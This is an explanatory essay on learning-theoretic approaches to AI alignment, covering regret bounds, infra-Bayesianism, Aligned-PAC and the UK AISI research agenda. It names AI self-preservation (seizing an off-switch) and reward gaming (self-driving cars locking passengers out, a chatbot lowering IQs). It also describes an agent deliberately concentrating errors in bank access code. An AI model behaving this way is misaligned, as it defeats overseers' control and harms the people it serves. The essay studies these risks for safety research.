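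Kosoy points out that we observe only one universe, which is not even among those in the prior, so it isn't clear why an agent that does best on average over the prior should do well in ours. She also thinks that learning means having a performance guarantee for each environment. An agent has learned a fact when it behaves as well as anyone who knew that fact could, so learning which hypothesis is true means converging to the best behaviour for that hypothesis. Such a guarantee also shows how much data the learning takes. If an AI is supposed to learn human values, its designers need to know whether it can do so in a practical amount of time.

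Her other argument is from evolution. Natural selection shaped people to gather berries and run away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some general guarantee of success in unfamiliar environments, though humans are only one example.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, had earlier defended frequentist methods, which judge a procedure by its worst expected result over all the possibilities and therefore need no prior. A reader objected that in at least one possible world, a hostile AI wins whatever anyone does. Judged by the worst case, every action is then equally bad, so the method gives no reason to try to help in the worlds where people could survive. Steinhardt agreed. He thought frequentist statistics might offer a way around the problem, but he expected that a working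 AI would need Bayesian ideas somewhere.

Measuring regret instead of reward removes this difficulty. Suppose every action earns 0 in a doomed world, while in another world action A earns 10 and action B earns 2. The worst-case reward is 0 for both actions. Regret in the doomed world is also 0 for both, because even the best policy earns nothing there, so the other world determines the worst-case regret, which is 0 for A and 8 for B. But in some environments, no agent can keep its regret low.

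### Traps

Kosoy's simplest example has two environments. In one, action A leads permanently to a state with no reward, and action B leads permanently to a state with a reward of 1 at every step. In the other, the actions are swapped. The agent starts with no evidence about which environment it is in. If it takes A with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is pT in the first environment and (1 − p)T in the second, so it is at least T/2 in at least one of them. Regret per step doesn't shrink as T grows, because the agent gets evidence only after it has made an irreversible choice.

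Most regret bounds for reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent can start again. A learner that tries every action to find out what it does needs one of these assumptions. Neither holds in the real world, where an agent can fall off a cliff and people remember what it did to them. Aiming for the best average performance over a prior doesn't solve the problem either. With traps, approximating the best policy is NP-hard even when the prior contains only a handful of simple hypotheses, so no known algorithm can handle every case in a reasonable time.

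One of Kosoy's answers is to let the agent ask for help. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2021) explains this scheme, called delegative reinforcement learning. The AI and a human share one set of possible actions, such as the keys of a keyboard, and at each step the AI either acts or lets the human act. The AI takes only actions that it is fairly confident the human might take in the same situation, and it hands over control less often as it learns. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this scheme without assuming that the agent can restart or that the world has no traps, but she had to assume that the human never steps into a trap and sometimes takes the best action.

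A later version drops the first of these assumptions. It follows what she calls the Hippocratic principle, that an AI should not leave the user worse off, in the user's own judgment, than if the user had carried on alone. In Byrnes's illustration, a woman working on a hard problem has at most a 1% chance of disaster in the next hour. The AI imagines five things she might do in that hour and picks the one it expects her to be happiest with afterwards. Even if it picks the worst of the five, the risk of disaster is at most about 5%. The AI takes over the keyboard only if the likely gain outweighs this extra risk. The user still has to judge her own prospects accurately.

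### The password game

An environment can also be hopeless to learn even when every mistake is reversible. Suppose an agent types zeros and ones into a terminal with an n-digit password. The right password takes the agent to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it stays there. A wrong one sends it back to the beginning and gives no reward.

This game is simple by the usual measures. It takes only about n bits to describe, beyond the fixed rules, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in about n steps. Yet regret grows much faster here than in some simpler settings, where it grows modestly with the amount of information to be learned, because the terminal gives no partial credit and the agent can only guess. With 20 digits there are 1,048,576 passwords, and the agent needs about half a million attempts on average, or about 10 million keystrokes.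 With 40 digits it needs about 550 billion attempts.

No agent could do better, so Kosoy faults the guarantee. A theory of learning must either allow regret exponential in the length of the description or assume a class of environments that is rich enough to be realistic but contains no such games. She lists finding such a class as one of her open problems, and thinks it plausible that today's deep learning already exploits something like it.

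### When no hypothesis is true

An agent would face both of these obstacles even if its hypotheses included the truth. Kosoy expects that real agents' hypotheses will not include it, because the world is too complicated for them to model exactly. How much this matters depends on how the hypotheses are wrong. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an observer who believes that a coin has some fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, this observer should give the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the estimate settles at one half, which is wrong but tolerable.

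Now suppose the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 15 tosses there have been ten tails, so the observer gives another tail a probability of 11/17, or about 65%. The next 16 tosses are all heads. By the end of that run the observer gives another head a probability of exactly two thirds, and 32 tails follow. However long this continues, the observer is most confident at the end of each run, just before the coin gives the opposite result for twice as long.

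The problem is harder when there are other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, her simulation enters an infinite loop. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoided this with agents that consult a special kind of oracle, but all the agents have to use the same one, as though a single designer had made them compatible.

A commenter on Gelb's article doubted that a learner needs to be able to simulate what it learns about. Suppose a black box takes in a network and reports either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another or the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both are very hard to compute. But if the learner gives the box a network of ten points that are all connected, the answer is ten in the first case and one in the second, so the learner needs only one query to find out which size the box reports.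 The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that a class of hypotheses that people can write down and an agent can learn will hardly ever contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right about the universe, but the example does show that a learner can sometimes easily recognise the correct hypothesis even when it is very hard to compute.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

Kosoy and Appel's framework, infra-Bayesianism, allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such probability distributions, and the agent takes no view on which is right. Suppose the world is an endless string of digits in which every odd-numbered digit is zero and the others follow no pattern a computer could work out. No computable hypothesis describes this world completely.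 But the set of all distributions under which the odd-numbered digits are zero is a true hypothesis, and the agent can learn it and use it. The framework therefore needs only a much weaker form of realizability, in which some of the agent's partial descriptions have to be true but none has to be complete.

When the agent has no probabilities to average over, it judges each option by its worst case. For example, a bet might pay 1 with a probability known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.6, and 0 otherwise. A Bayesian has to choose a prior over this range. If she spreads it evenly, she values the bet at 0.45 and prefers it to a sure 0.4. An infra-Bayesian agent values the bet at 0.3, its lowest expected value under any probability in the range, so the agent takes the sure 0.4. The agent can also assign ordinary probabilities to whole hypotheses. If it considers the ranges 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.5 to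 0.9 equally likely, it values the bet at the average of the two worst cases, 0.3 and 0.5, which is 0.4.

Learning from evidence is harder because the worst case can change along the way. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn, and the agent can choose a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is black or yellow, or one that pays 1 if it is red or yellow. The first ticket wins with probability 60/90 whatever the proportion. The second might win with probability only 30/90, so the agent plans to take the first. It then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it simply applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set, the worst case for the first ticket is that the urn holds no black balls, which makes the ticket worthless. The worst case for the second is that the urn holds 60 black balls, which still leaves a one-third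 chance of red. The agent would now switch tickets, against its own plan, even if it could have predicted the news from the start.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by recording the expected payoff under each distribution from the cases the evidence has ruled out. If there are b black balls and y yellow ones, the first ticket gets b/90 for black and keeps its y/90 for yellow, which always totals 60/90. The second gets 30/90 for red and keeps its y/90 for yellow, which may be zero. The agent therefore sticks to its plan. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had described an equivalent rule in different mathematical language.

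Gelb uses a bet to argue that this caution can save an agent from certain loss. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with a one-half chance that the answer is yes. A very good predictor named Omega picks one and offers a bet on the answer that wins $1.10 or loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, sees the bet as favourable. But he has only a one-in-four chance of being right about both questions, so three times out of four Omega can pick one he will get wrong. His expected result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents per bet. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian agent, has no fixed probabilities for which question Omega will pick. In her worst case every way of betting loses money, so she declines. Gelb concludes that Bob must either lose or believe in some odd causal link between his bets and the answers.

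### What has been proved

The objection to Steinhardt does not apply to this kind of pessimism, because of how Appel and Kosoy (2025) define regret in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. If one hypothesis guarantees an average of 0.4 and the agent averages 0.4, it has no regret under that hypothesis, even if it could have had 0.8. But several hypotheses may be true together, and if another guarantees 0.7 from a different choice, an agent with low regret under both has to average close to 0.7. The hypothesis that anything might happen guarantees nothing, so it gives the agent no reason to stop pursuing the rewards that other hypotheses guarantee.

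*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) gave the first substantial bound, for an agent that chooses repeatedly between options, each with a fixed but unknown set of distributions. In the linear case, where a few numbers determine all these sets, the bound on regret grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. The bound is also proportional to the square of the number of dimensions in the class of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy removed the square, which makes the bound a hundred times smaller for a class with a hundred dimensions.

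They also proved a bound for agents that act over several steps. Each episode lasts H steps, during which the agent moves between S states, with A actions available in each state. After every action, an adversary chooses what happens from a set that the agent does not know. Over T episodes, regret grows no faster than H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3), so after a million episodes the part that depends on T is 1,000 instead of 10,000. However, the new bound rises much faster with the number of states. If we ignore constants and adjust for a difference in how the two results scale rewards, the new bound is better only when T exceeds about S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions.

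The algorithm behind these results includes a prediction market, as logical induction does. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money whenever the market's predictions differ too much from what a true hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets prices so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep winning forever under this rule, so the predictions cannot stay wrong for long. With high probability, the total error remains below ln(2|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of hypotheses and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For a million hypotheses and a 5% chance of failure, this bound is about 17.5, however many rounds the agent plays. As in PAC learning, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

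The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast one exists with a similar bound. Their theorem also does not cover lasting traps, because each episode starts afresh. Kosoy's delegative scheme handles traps, but its bound depends on the number of hypotheses, one of which must be true. An agent in the real world would face both difficulties together. Few people are working on this. CORAL, the small laboratory where Kosoy leads research, sought money to hire a third researcher. Its appeal on the funding site Manifund, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, raised nothing.

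*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first infra-Bayesian agent to be programmed, which handles simple one-step choices. In one test it chose between two slot machines whose chance of paying out could change at every play, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. It always played the second, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4, and would have continued even if the first had kept paying more. That is sensible if an opponent sets the odds. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with an even prior over the permitted range would make the same choice.

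Another test included a trap. One machine gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the better machine occasionally caused a disaster, a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to whether its world was risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, it met disaster in 4% of runs, with a median regret of 9.6. A Bayesian agent whose prior matched the true 99% did exactly as well. A Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure that its world was safe met disaster in 65% of runs, with a median regret of about 610. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution kept it playing the worse machine, and its median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. The experiment suggests how much harm a wrong prior can do, though few designers would choose one that was almost exactly backwards.

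The agent also did well at Newcomb's problem, which is related to the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. An open box holds $1. A closed box holds $10 if a predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, players who take only the closed box average $9 and those who take both average $2. Standard causal reasoning still recommends taking both, since the contents are already fixed. The infra-Bayesian agent evaluates whole policies, including the predictor's response to them, and took only the closed box whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time. But the programmers had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Aryal and colleagues also describe their agent's regret bounds as better than those of classical methods but still linear, so the bounds don't guarantee that regret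 per step shrinks.

### Is there still a need for logic?

Kosoy says that logical induction helped to move her away from complete Bayesian hypotheses and towards partial ones, though she doesn't think logic was the important part. She finds it inadequate as a theory of agents. It guarantees good beliefs, whereas she wants guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals. It learns from theorems that arrive in a fixed order, which she calls "astronomically inefficient", when an agent ought to decide which programs are worth running. It doesn't use what it has learned to improve how it learns. Like the reviewers of 2016, she also finds no useful limit on how long it takes or how much computing it needs.

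Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, defended logic in an exchange with her in 2019. A chess player who has just learned the rules can work through positions mentally, so they need time to think more than they need further games. In the same way, Demski argued, an agent that learns from reasoning has had "lots of tries" before its first real one. This is useful in a world with traps, where the agent may not get a second real try. He also valued logical induction for showing what it means to make good conjectures in mathematics, whether or not it led to better regret bounds.

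Kosoy agreed that agents should be able to learn by thinking, but saw no need for them to prove theorems. She proposed instead an agent connected to a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. It learns about programs by trying them, as it learns about everything else. Suppose it notices that some physical process behaves like a certain short program. It needs few observations to learn this because the program is short, but the program runs too slowly to be useful when the agent has to act. In its spare time, the agent discovers that a much longer program gives the same answers quickly, so it can use that one instead. Learning the long program from observations alone would have taken far too many of them. Kosoy called the idea half-baked at the time, and in 2023 it was still one of her research directions. She also rejected Demski's talk of "learning-theoretic agents" that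 can't get things right first time, because if a theorem of learning theory shows that something is impossible, it is impossible for every agent, including those that use logic.

Kosoy later came to see the two approaches as less opposed. An agent with beliefs about what programs will output has beliefs about mathematical facts. One partial hypothesis can also imply another, and two can combine in ways that correspond to "and" and "or", though nothing corresponds to "not". She now expects some kind of logic to emerge from learning theory, so that researchers could find out which logic intelligent agents need instead of guessing beforehand.

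When Kosoy remarked that MIRI had been very keen on logic and had mostly ignored learning theory, its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed. He wrote that MIRI had looked "under some street lights where the light was better" because it didn't think that others who were blundering around in the dark were helping much. It wanted to train people on problems with formal criteria sharp enough for even inexperienced thinkers to see that an answer is wrong. Kosoy replied that the street light had helped to define several problems, including Newcomb's problem and trust in a successor, but that the solutions were elsewhere. She thought the approach had served its purpose if it was meant as training, but that if it came from despair, the despair was unjustified, because in the past century people had built game theory, information theory and the theory of computation from vague concepts and with little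 data. In her view, a theory of agents needs only a few more advances of the same kind.

### Byrnes's doubts

Byrnes admires Kosoy's work and thinks she should continue, but he suspects that her proofs would leave out the hard part. His example is an AI that might seize control of its own off-switch. Kosoy's approach is to define an objective on which such an AI would score badly, then prove that the AI being designed will score well, which implies that it won't seize the switch. The proof never needs to mention off-switches. This seems too easy to Byrnes, who has found the problem very hard for every plausible design he has considered. Kosoy compares her approach to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure covers every possible attack without listing them, provided that its assumptions hold. She adds that finding such a protocol takes a lot of work and that some of the assumptions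 remain unproved.

Byrnes mainly worries about how a very capable system would come by its hypotheses. An agent that only adjusts the probabilities of hypotheses on a list has no goals of its own in doing so, but he doubts that such an agent could invent new concepts as people do. He thinks this requires trying out lines of thought, setting subgoals and learning which thoughts are useful. A system that does this while trying to understand the world might work out that controlling its off-switch would help. In that case, nobody could prove a regret bound for it without first dealing with the danger directly. Kosoy agrees that agents must learn how to think, and says her agent with a computer is meant to formalise this. She denies that her approach is limited to agents that update a list, because a regret bound is a standard that any kind of algorithm can meet. She believes that deep reinforcement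 learning already meets one, although nobody yet knows how to state it.

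## The case for treating alignment as generalisation from data

Kosoy uses learning theory to describe an agent with a utility function, but other researchers use it without assuming an agent. They see a trained system as a rule that fits the cases its designers gave it, and they consider it safe if it also behaves well in new cases and by standards not used in training. They need to know how far success in training carries over, but not whether the system has coherent preferences or can reason about its own program. Dewey leaned towards this approach in 2017, when he thought research on learning from people was more promising than MIRI's agenda.

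### Learning a concept from examples

Yudkowsky had argued that a concept that a machine learns from examples may fail in a new environment, partly because human values are complicated and partly because the examples may not cover the cases that matter. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, who later led MIRI's work on machine learning, examined how learning theory could address this problem. Her post, *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, covers three kinds of guarantee.

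Uniform convergence and online learning don't answer Yudkowsky's objection. Uniform convergence guarantees that every rule's training error is close to its true error, but only for cases from the same distribution as the training data. Online learning makes few mistakes, but one of them may still be on a crucial decision.

Taylor saw more promise in active learning, in which the algorithm chooses its own questions. It looks for a case that splits its remaining hypotheses in half and asks a person for the right answer. Each answer eliminates half the hypotheses, so ten questions are enough to narrow 1,024 hypotheses to one. In principle, the system can learn the right concept before it acts on it.

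Such questions don't always exist. Suppose the 1,024 hypotheses are one simple rule and 1,023 variants, each differing from it in a single case. If the simple rule is correct, each question eliminates only one variant, and the algorithm may need 1,023 questions. A class that includes all computer programs contains many families like this. Taylor thought that a preference for simple rules might help but didn't know whether it would work. The difficulty is serious for safety because an AI that behaves well except in one unusual situation is a variant of this kind.

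A commenter suspected that success depended mostly on the choice of hypotheses. Taylor largely agreed, because a class of hypotheses tends to be either hard to divide or not very general. She also pointed out that an AI might learn to judge written descriptions of moral choices as people do, but to use this skill it would have to translate its own model of the world into such descriptions. That model might make no sense to a human.

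### MIRI's trial of machine learning

The following year MIRI (2016) assigned half its team to the new question of what would follow if methods like those of current machine learning turned out to be enough for general AI. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) surveyed eight problems that would then arise. One was how a system that has seen a hundred burritos could make more without producing abnormal ones, such as tiny burritos that technically count.

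The problem closest to learning theory was how to detect ambiguity. Suppose a classifier's training photographs show tanks only on cloudy days and other things only on sunny days. A rule that detects tanks and a rule that detects clouds fit these photographs equally well. When the classifier is given a photograph of a tank in sunshine, it should detect that the two rules disagree and query its operators.

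MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a talk by Taylor, describes a game called "Knows What It Knows" learning. For each new case, the learner either estimates a probability or abstains. If it abstains, it receives a person's label for the case. It loses if any estimate is off by more than ε. A good strategy is to keep all the models that have done well so far and to answer only when they agree to within ε. The learner can then win with high probability, without abstaining too often, provided that its class of models is either small and finite or linear with few dimensions.

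This guarantee is stronger than a limit on the total number of mistakes, because it allows none. But it holds only for very simple classes of models, and only if one of the models is true. Taylor was looking for a weaker assumption, under which the learner's prior can be wrong but must give every possibility at least a fixed fraction of the probability it should have. She reported promising early results for some tasks.

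A handful of people worked on MIRI's machine learning agenda for about a year before moving on to other projects. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) rated the previous year's progress from 1 to 5. Error tolerance got 1 and value specification got 2, both below the predicted 3, and most of the machine learning agenda fell into these two areas. Logical uncertainty, together with related work on induction, got 5. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) called the machine learning agenda "less obviously tractable" than MIRI's other agendas. Because the trial was so small and short, it is weak evidence of what a larger effort could achieve.

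### Learners that cannot steer the world

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, argued that most machine learning doesn't raise the problems that worry theorists of ideal agents. They call a learner strategic if its actions change the world while it is still optimising, so that it can raise its score by changing the world. They prove that an algorithm that fits a rule to a fixed dataset is not strategic by this definition. Such an algorithm may still cause harm after release. They mention Netflix's recommendations, which led to binge viewing, but they put such effects in the same category as methane from cows.

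They worry about a product that learns from data, goes on sale, and then keeps learning by trial and error in the real world. They imagine a fleet of self-driving cars that earns rewards for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping close to the legal speed. One day all the cars stop. When the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive away at exactly the legal speed, earning a nearly perfect reward. In another example, a chatbot whose goal is to make people happy learns that people with lower IQs are happier, and starts lowering people's IQs. They propose confining this kind of learning to a simulator, where a person can check the resulting behaviour before release. This assumes that the person can recognise a bad outcome, which would be easy with the empty cars but harder with the chatbot, because its effect might take a generation to be noticed.

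The proof covers less of AI today than it did in 2020, because developers now routinely add reinforcement learning to training on text. The definition also concerns only training, so a model that has learned from a fixed body of text can still make plans and act on the world when people use it as an agent.

### Requirements in place of a single objective

Two of the three, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, have since proposed a general theory in *Alignment via Generalization* (2026). Their main example is again a self-driving car, and Shashua co-founded Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They define the alignment problem as the gap between what designers want and the proxy, or measurable stand-in, that they use in training. A company building self-driving cars wants them to be safe and comfortable but has no formula for this, so it may instead train a model to predict what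 human drivers do.

Imitating human drivers is a reasonable proxy for driving well, but many people roll through stop signs, and a good imitator will too. Rare events are a bigger problem. Suppose a human driver swerved around an obstacle, and the model gave swerving a probability of only 50%. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.5, which is 0.69. If such hazards make up one scene in 10,000, they add only 0.00007 to the average loss. A model that predicts ordinary driving very slightly better than its rival will therefore score better, even if it would hit the obstacle half the time.

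Engineers deal with this by adding separate tests for stop signs, hazards and so on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua turn the practice into a framework called Aligned-PAC. Each requirement (they call it a proxy) has a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of situations and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. One requirement might be to imitate human drivers tolerably well on ordinary roads, and another to keep the collision rate below some figure in a set of hazardous scenes. A further distribution, T, gives the probability of drawing each requirement. The aim is to find a system h that minimises

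P[ the average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D is greater than τ ]

where the probability is over requirements drawn from T. In other words, the system should violate as few requirements as possible, weighted by their probability. Once it meets a requirement, doing even better earns nothing, so smoother driving on empty roads can't make up for collisions. Hazards can also have a large weight in T however rare they are on the road.

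Ordinary PAC learning is the case with only one requirement, which is low loss. With many requirements, the learner has to generalise to new requirements as well as new situations. Designers can therefore hold back requirements for testing, just as they hold back examples. A system that has only learned to satisfy its training requirements will probably do worse on those held back.

### How much testing it takes

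Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure this difference with squared violations. If a requirement allows a loss of 0.1 and the system's loss is 0.3, the violation is 0.2 and counts as 0.04. If the loss is 0.05, the violation is zero. The misalignment gap is the average squared violation over all requirements in T minus the average over the training requirements. A large gap means the training results make the system look better than it is. A small gap is reassuring only if those results are good, because a system that fails every requirement equally has no gap.

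To estimate the gap, testers draw N fresh requirements from T and k new examples for each. They do the same for N draws from the training requirements, then subtract one average from the other. The first theorem is that the estimate lies within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ if

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε

with both rounded up. For an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is 3,506 and k is 10. The testers need 3,506 fresh requirements and 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples, half of them from the training requirements.

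These numbers allow for two kinds of error in each average. An unlucky draw of requirements may shift it by 0.025. Ten examples also give only a rough estimate of the system's loss on a requirement, and squaring turns this noise into an upward bias of at most 1/(4k), which is 0.025 for k = 10. The errors add up to 0.05 for each average and 0.1 for the difference. Testing more requirements doesn't remove the bias. For example, a system that fails at random half the time exactly meets a threshold of 0.5, so it should score zero, but with ten examples per requirement its average score is 0.0125.

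The number of test cases needed does not depend on the size of the network. The simple PAC bound required 22 billion images for a network with ten million weights because it had to hold for every rule that training might select. Here the testers fix the system first, so they have only one rule to check. If the designers then use the results to improve the system, they need a fresh test.

An accuracy of 0.1 still allows substantial errors, though. A system that meets all its training requirements but misses every new one by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a gap of only 0.09. Reaching an accuracy of 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples.

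A second method reduces the total number of examples by testing most requirements on only a few. The testers first score many requirements on one example each, which gives a badly biased average. They then estimate how much the average would change with two examples instead of one, with four instead of two, and so on. For each correction, they draw a requirement, score the system on a batch of examples, and subtract the average of its scores on the two halves. The corrections shrink fast as the batches grow, so the testers need only a few large batches. The total number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

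With the sample sizes in the proof, the new method uses fewer examples than the simple method only at very high accuracy, when ε falls to about 0.0015. At ε = 0.1, it takes about 4 million examples and a million fresh requirements, far more than the simple method. It always uses more requirements, which are likely to be harder to supply than examples.

Designers may find a simple pass-or-fail check more useful. Suppose the testers draw 60 requirements with 35 examples each, or 2,100 examples in total, and accept the system only if it passes all 60. If the system really misses more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1, its chance of passing is at most 5%. A system that only just meets its requirements will often fail by chance, so a good system needs to exceed them by some margin.

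### Training on many requirements at once

These tests apply to a finished system. To build one that will pass, it isn't enough to minimise the average loss over all requirements, because gains on some could pay for failures on others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua adapt boosting, an established technique that trains a series of models and puts more weight each time on what the earlier ones got wrong. Their version starts with equal weights on all the training requirements and repeats three steps:

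1. Train a model to minimise the weighted average loss.
2. Test it on fresh examples from each requirement.
3. Shift weight towards the requirements it misses by most.

The finished system picks one of the resulting models at random for each task, such as a car journey. If the models kept missing a requirement, its weight would grow until it strongly influenced training. The loss for each requirement, averaged over the models, therefore ends up below its threshold.

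The proof assumes that some single model meets practically every requirement with a margin to spare. It also assumes that training comes close to the best possible weighted loss, on new examples as well as old ones, for every set of weights that arises. How long the method takes depends on how much of the margin is left after subtracting any shortfall in training. With 100 requirements and a remaining margin of 0.1, the theorem calls for 24,355 rounds, each of which trains a model. Nobody could do this with a large language model unless each round were a very light adjustment or far fewer rounds were enough in practice. The guarantee also applies only to the average over models, so the model used on a particular occasion might be a bad one.

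A larger gap in the theory is that the guarantee covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua can test whether a trained system also meets new requirements, but they leave open how many requirements it must train on before it will. The answer is easy only in restricted cases, such as a finite class of models whose exact loss on each requirement is known. They have restated alignment as a problem of generalisation and shown how to measure that generalisation, but they have not yet proved that training will achieve it.

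### When approval of answers is enough to learn from

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, prove when learning will succeed on a narrower task. An existing model produces several candidate answers to each prompt, and the training data show which are acceptable. The learner must pick an acceptable answer from the candidates for a new prompt. They assume that the existing model always has at least some fixed chance of giving an acceptable answer. If that chance is one in five, 21 candidates will include an acceptable one 99% of the time.

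The learner considers a class of possible reward functions, each of which marks every answer as good or bad. Given d pairs of answers, each pair belonging to some prompt, there are 2^d ways to choose a winner from every pair. If, for each of these ways, some function in the class marks all the winners good and all the losers bad, the class places no constraint on those pairs. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set of pairs exists. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can succeed if and only if this dimension is finite. If it is infinite, then however many examples the learner sees, there are pairs about which the examples give no information, and the learner can only guess.

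A learner can meet this condition without being able to learn everything people approve of. Suppose every prompt has a cautious answer, which is always acceptable, and a bold answer, which is acceptable for some prompts and not others, with no pattern. No finite sample can reveal all the acceptable bold answers. But the learner can choose the cautious answer whenever it is among the candidates, and otherwise choose the bold answer, which must be acceptable if any candidate is. The alignment dimension here is zero, and the learner needs no data.

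The obvious method is to fit a reward function to the data and then pick the answer it rates highest, but this can fail even in this easy case. A function that rates every bold answer outside the sample as good fits the data perfectly. It rates both answers to a new prompt as good, so a system that breaks the tie in favour of boldness may be wrong every time. In another of their examples, no method works if it chooses a good-or-bad reward function before it is given the candidate answers. They leave open whether a graded reward would do better.

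Their own method is a tournament. It learns to pick the good answer from a pair in which exactly one is good, then compares every pair of candidates and returns the one with the most wins. Suppose there are two good candidates and three bad ones, and every comparison between a good and a bad one is correct. Each good candidate wins at least three comparisons, while a bad one can win at most two, against the other bad ones, so the winner is always good. The number of prompts needed grows roughly in proportion to the dimension and to the square of the number of candidates.

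The theorem gives a complete answer, but only for a simplified version of the problem. Real judgements are rarely just good or bad, and annotators usually compare two answers instead of marking a long list. The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is in the class. Hanneke and colleagues work out the dimension only for toy classes, so developers can't yet use the result to determine whether people's actual standards are learnable.

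### The UK institute's research agenda

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built a research programme on this view. Its *Learning Theory* frames misalignment as a failure of learning, in which a model does well on its training loss but acts unsafely in another setting. The agenda sets out open problems for each stage at which this can happen, from the choice of training data to the learning that continues after release. The first funding round of the institute's Alignment Project drew over 800 applications and funded 60 projects, including some in learning theory. UK AISI puts the total funding available at £27 million.

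Much of the agenda concerns a problem that Taylor's active learner also faced, which is that infinitely many rules fit any set of training data but differ elsewhere. Which rule a network learns depends on its inductive biases, the preferences that its design and training method build in. The institute wants to know which choices favour honest behaviour and which favour deception, and whether developers could predict this early enough to change course. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) offer one account of a helpful bias, a preference for hypotheses that depend on as few features as possible. They begin with a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Every emerald seen so far is green, but it is also "grue", a word for things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards. A learner with this bias would reject the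 grue hypothesis because it depends on the date as well as the colour. Aaronson and colleagues argue that hypotheses that depend on few features generalise to new distributions under certain conditions.

The institute doesn't think a low average error is enough. Many theorems guarantee success in all but a fraction ε of cases and treat the failures as random, but UK AISI's alignment team worries that an advanced model could control where they fall. For example, if a coding agent makes a million changes with an error rate of 0.1%, the guarantee allows a thousand bad ones. These would be a nuisance if scattered at random, but could be a disaster if the agent were able to put them all in the code that controls access to a bank. One idea in the agenda is to apply online learning to the system's proposed actions before it carries any of them out.

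The institute still sees a need for a theory of agents. In its agenda, it calls for a decision theory that accounts for learning and limited computing power, because otherwise safety measures may stop working once a system rewrites its own decision rules. The agenda includes several of Kosoy's problems, such as finding a regret bound that holds even when there are traps and the true environment is outside the hypothesis class. The institute proposes password games as the standard test.

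### Who supplies the requirements?

The main objection to Aligned-PAC is that someone still has to choose requirements that represent what people want. Its guarantees are all relative to T, the distribution over requirements. If nobody thinks to include a requirement, its probability is zero, and a system can violate it every time and still pass every test. An important requirement can also be given too little weight. If a ban on helping to make nerve gas is one of 10,000 equally likely requirements, a system that ignores the ban can still satisfy 99.99% of them.

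Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept this and list how to construct T as an open problem. They argue that it is much easier to write many specific requirements than one objective that captures everything, and they suggest that an AI could do much of the writing. Given a description of the intended behaviour, the AI would propose requirements, build sets of situations to test them, and look for missing ones by studying how candidate models fail. They acknowledge that this AI might share blind spots with the system it is testing. If it adapts to that system, T is no longer fixed, so their theorems don't apply.

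*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) proves that when training data carries only limited information about people's values, there can be a minimum level of risk that no amount of such data will remove. An AI that writes requirements can draw on more than the description it receives, because it has learned a good deal about people from its own training, but whether it has learned the right things is again a question of generalisation.

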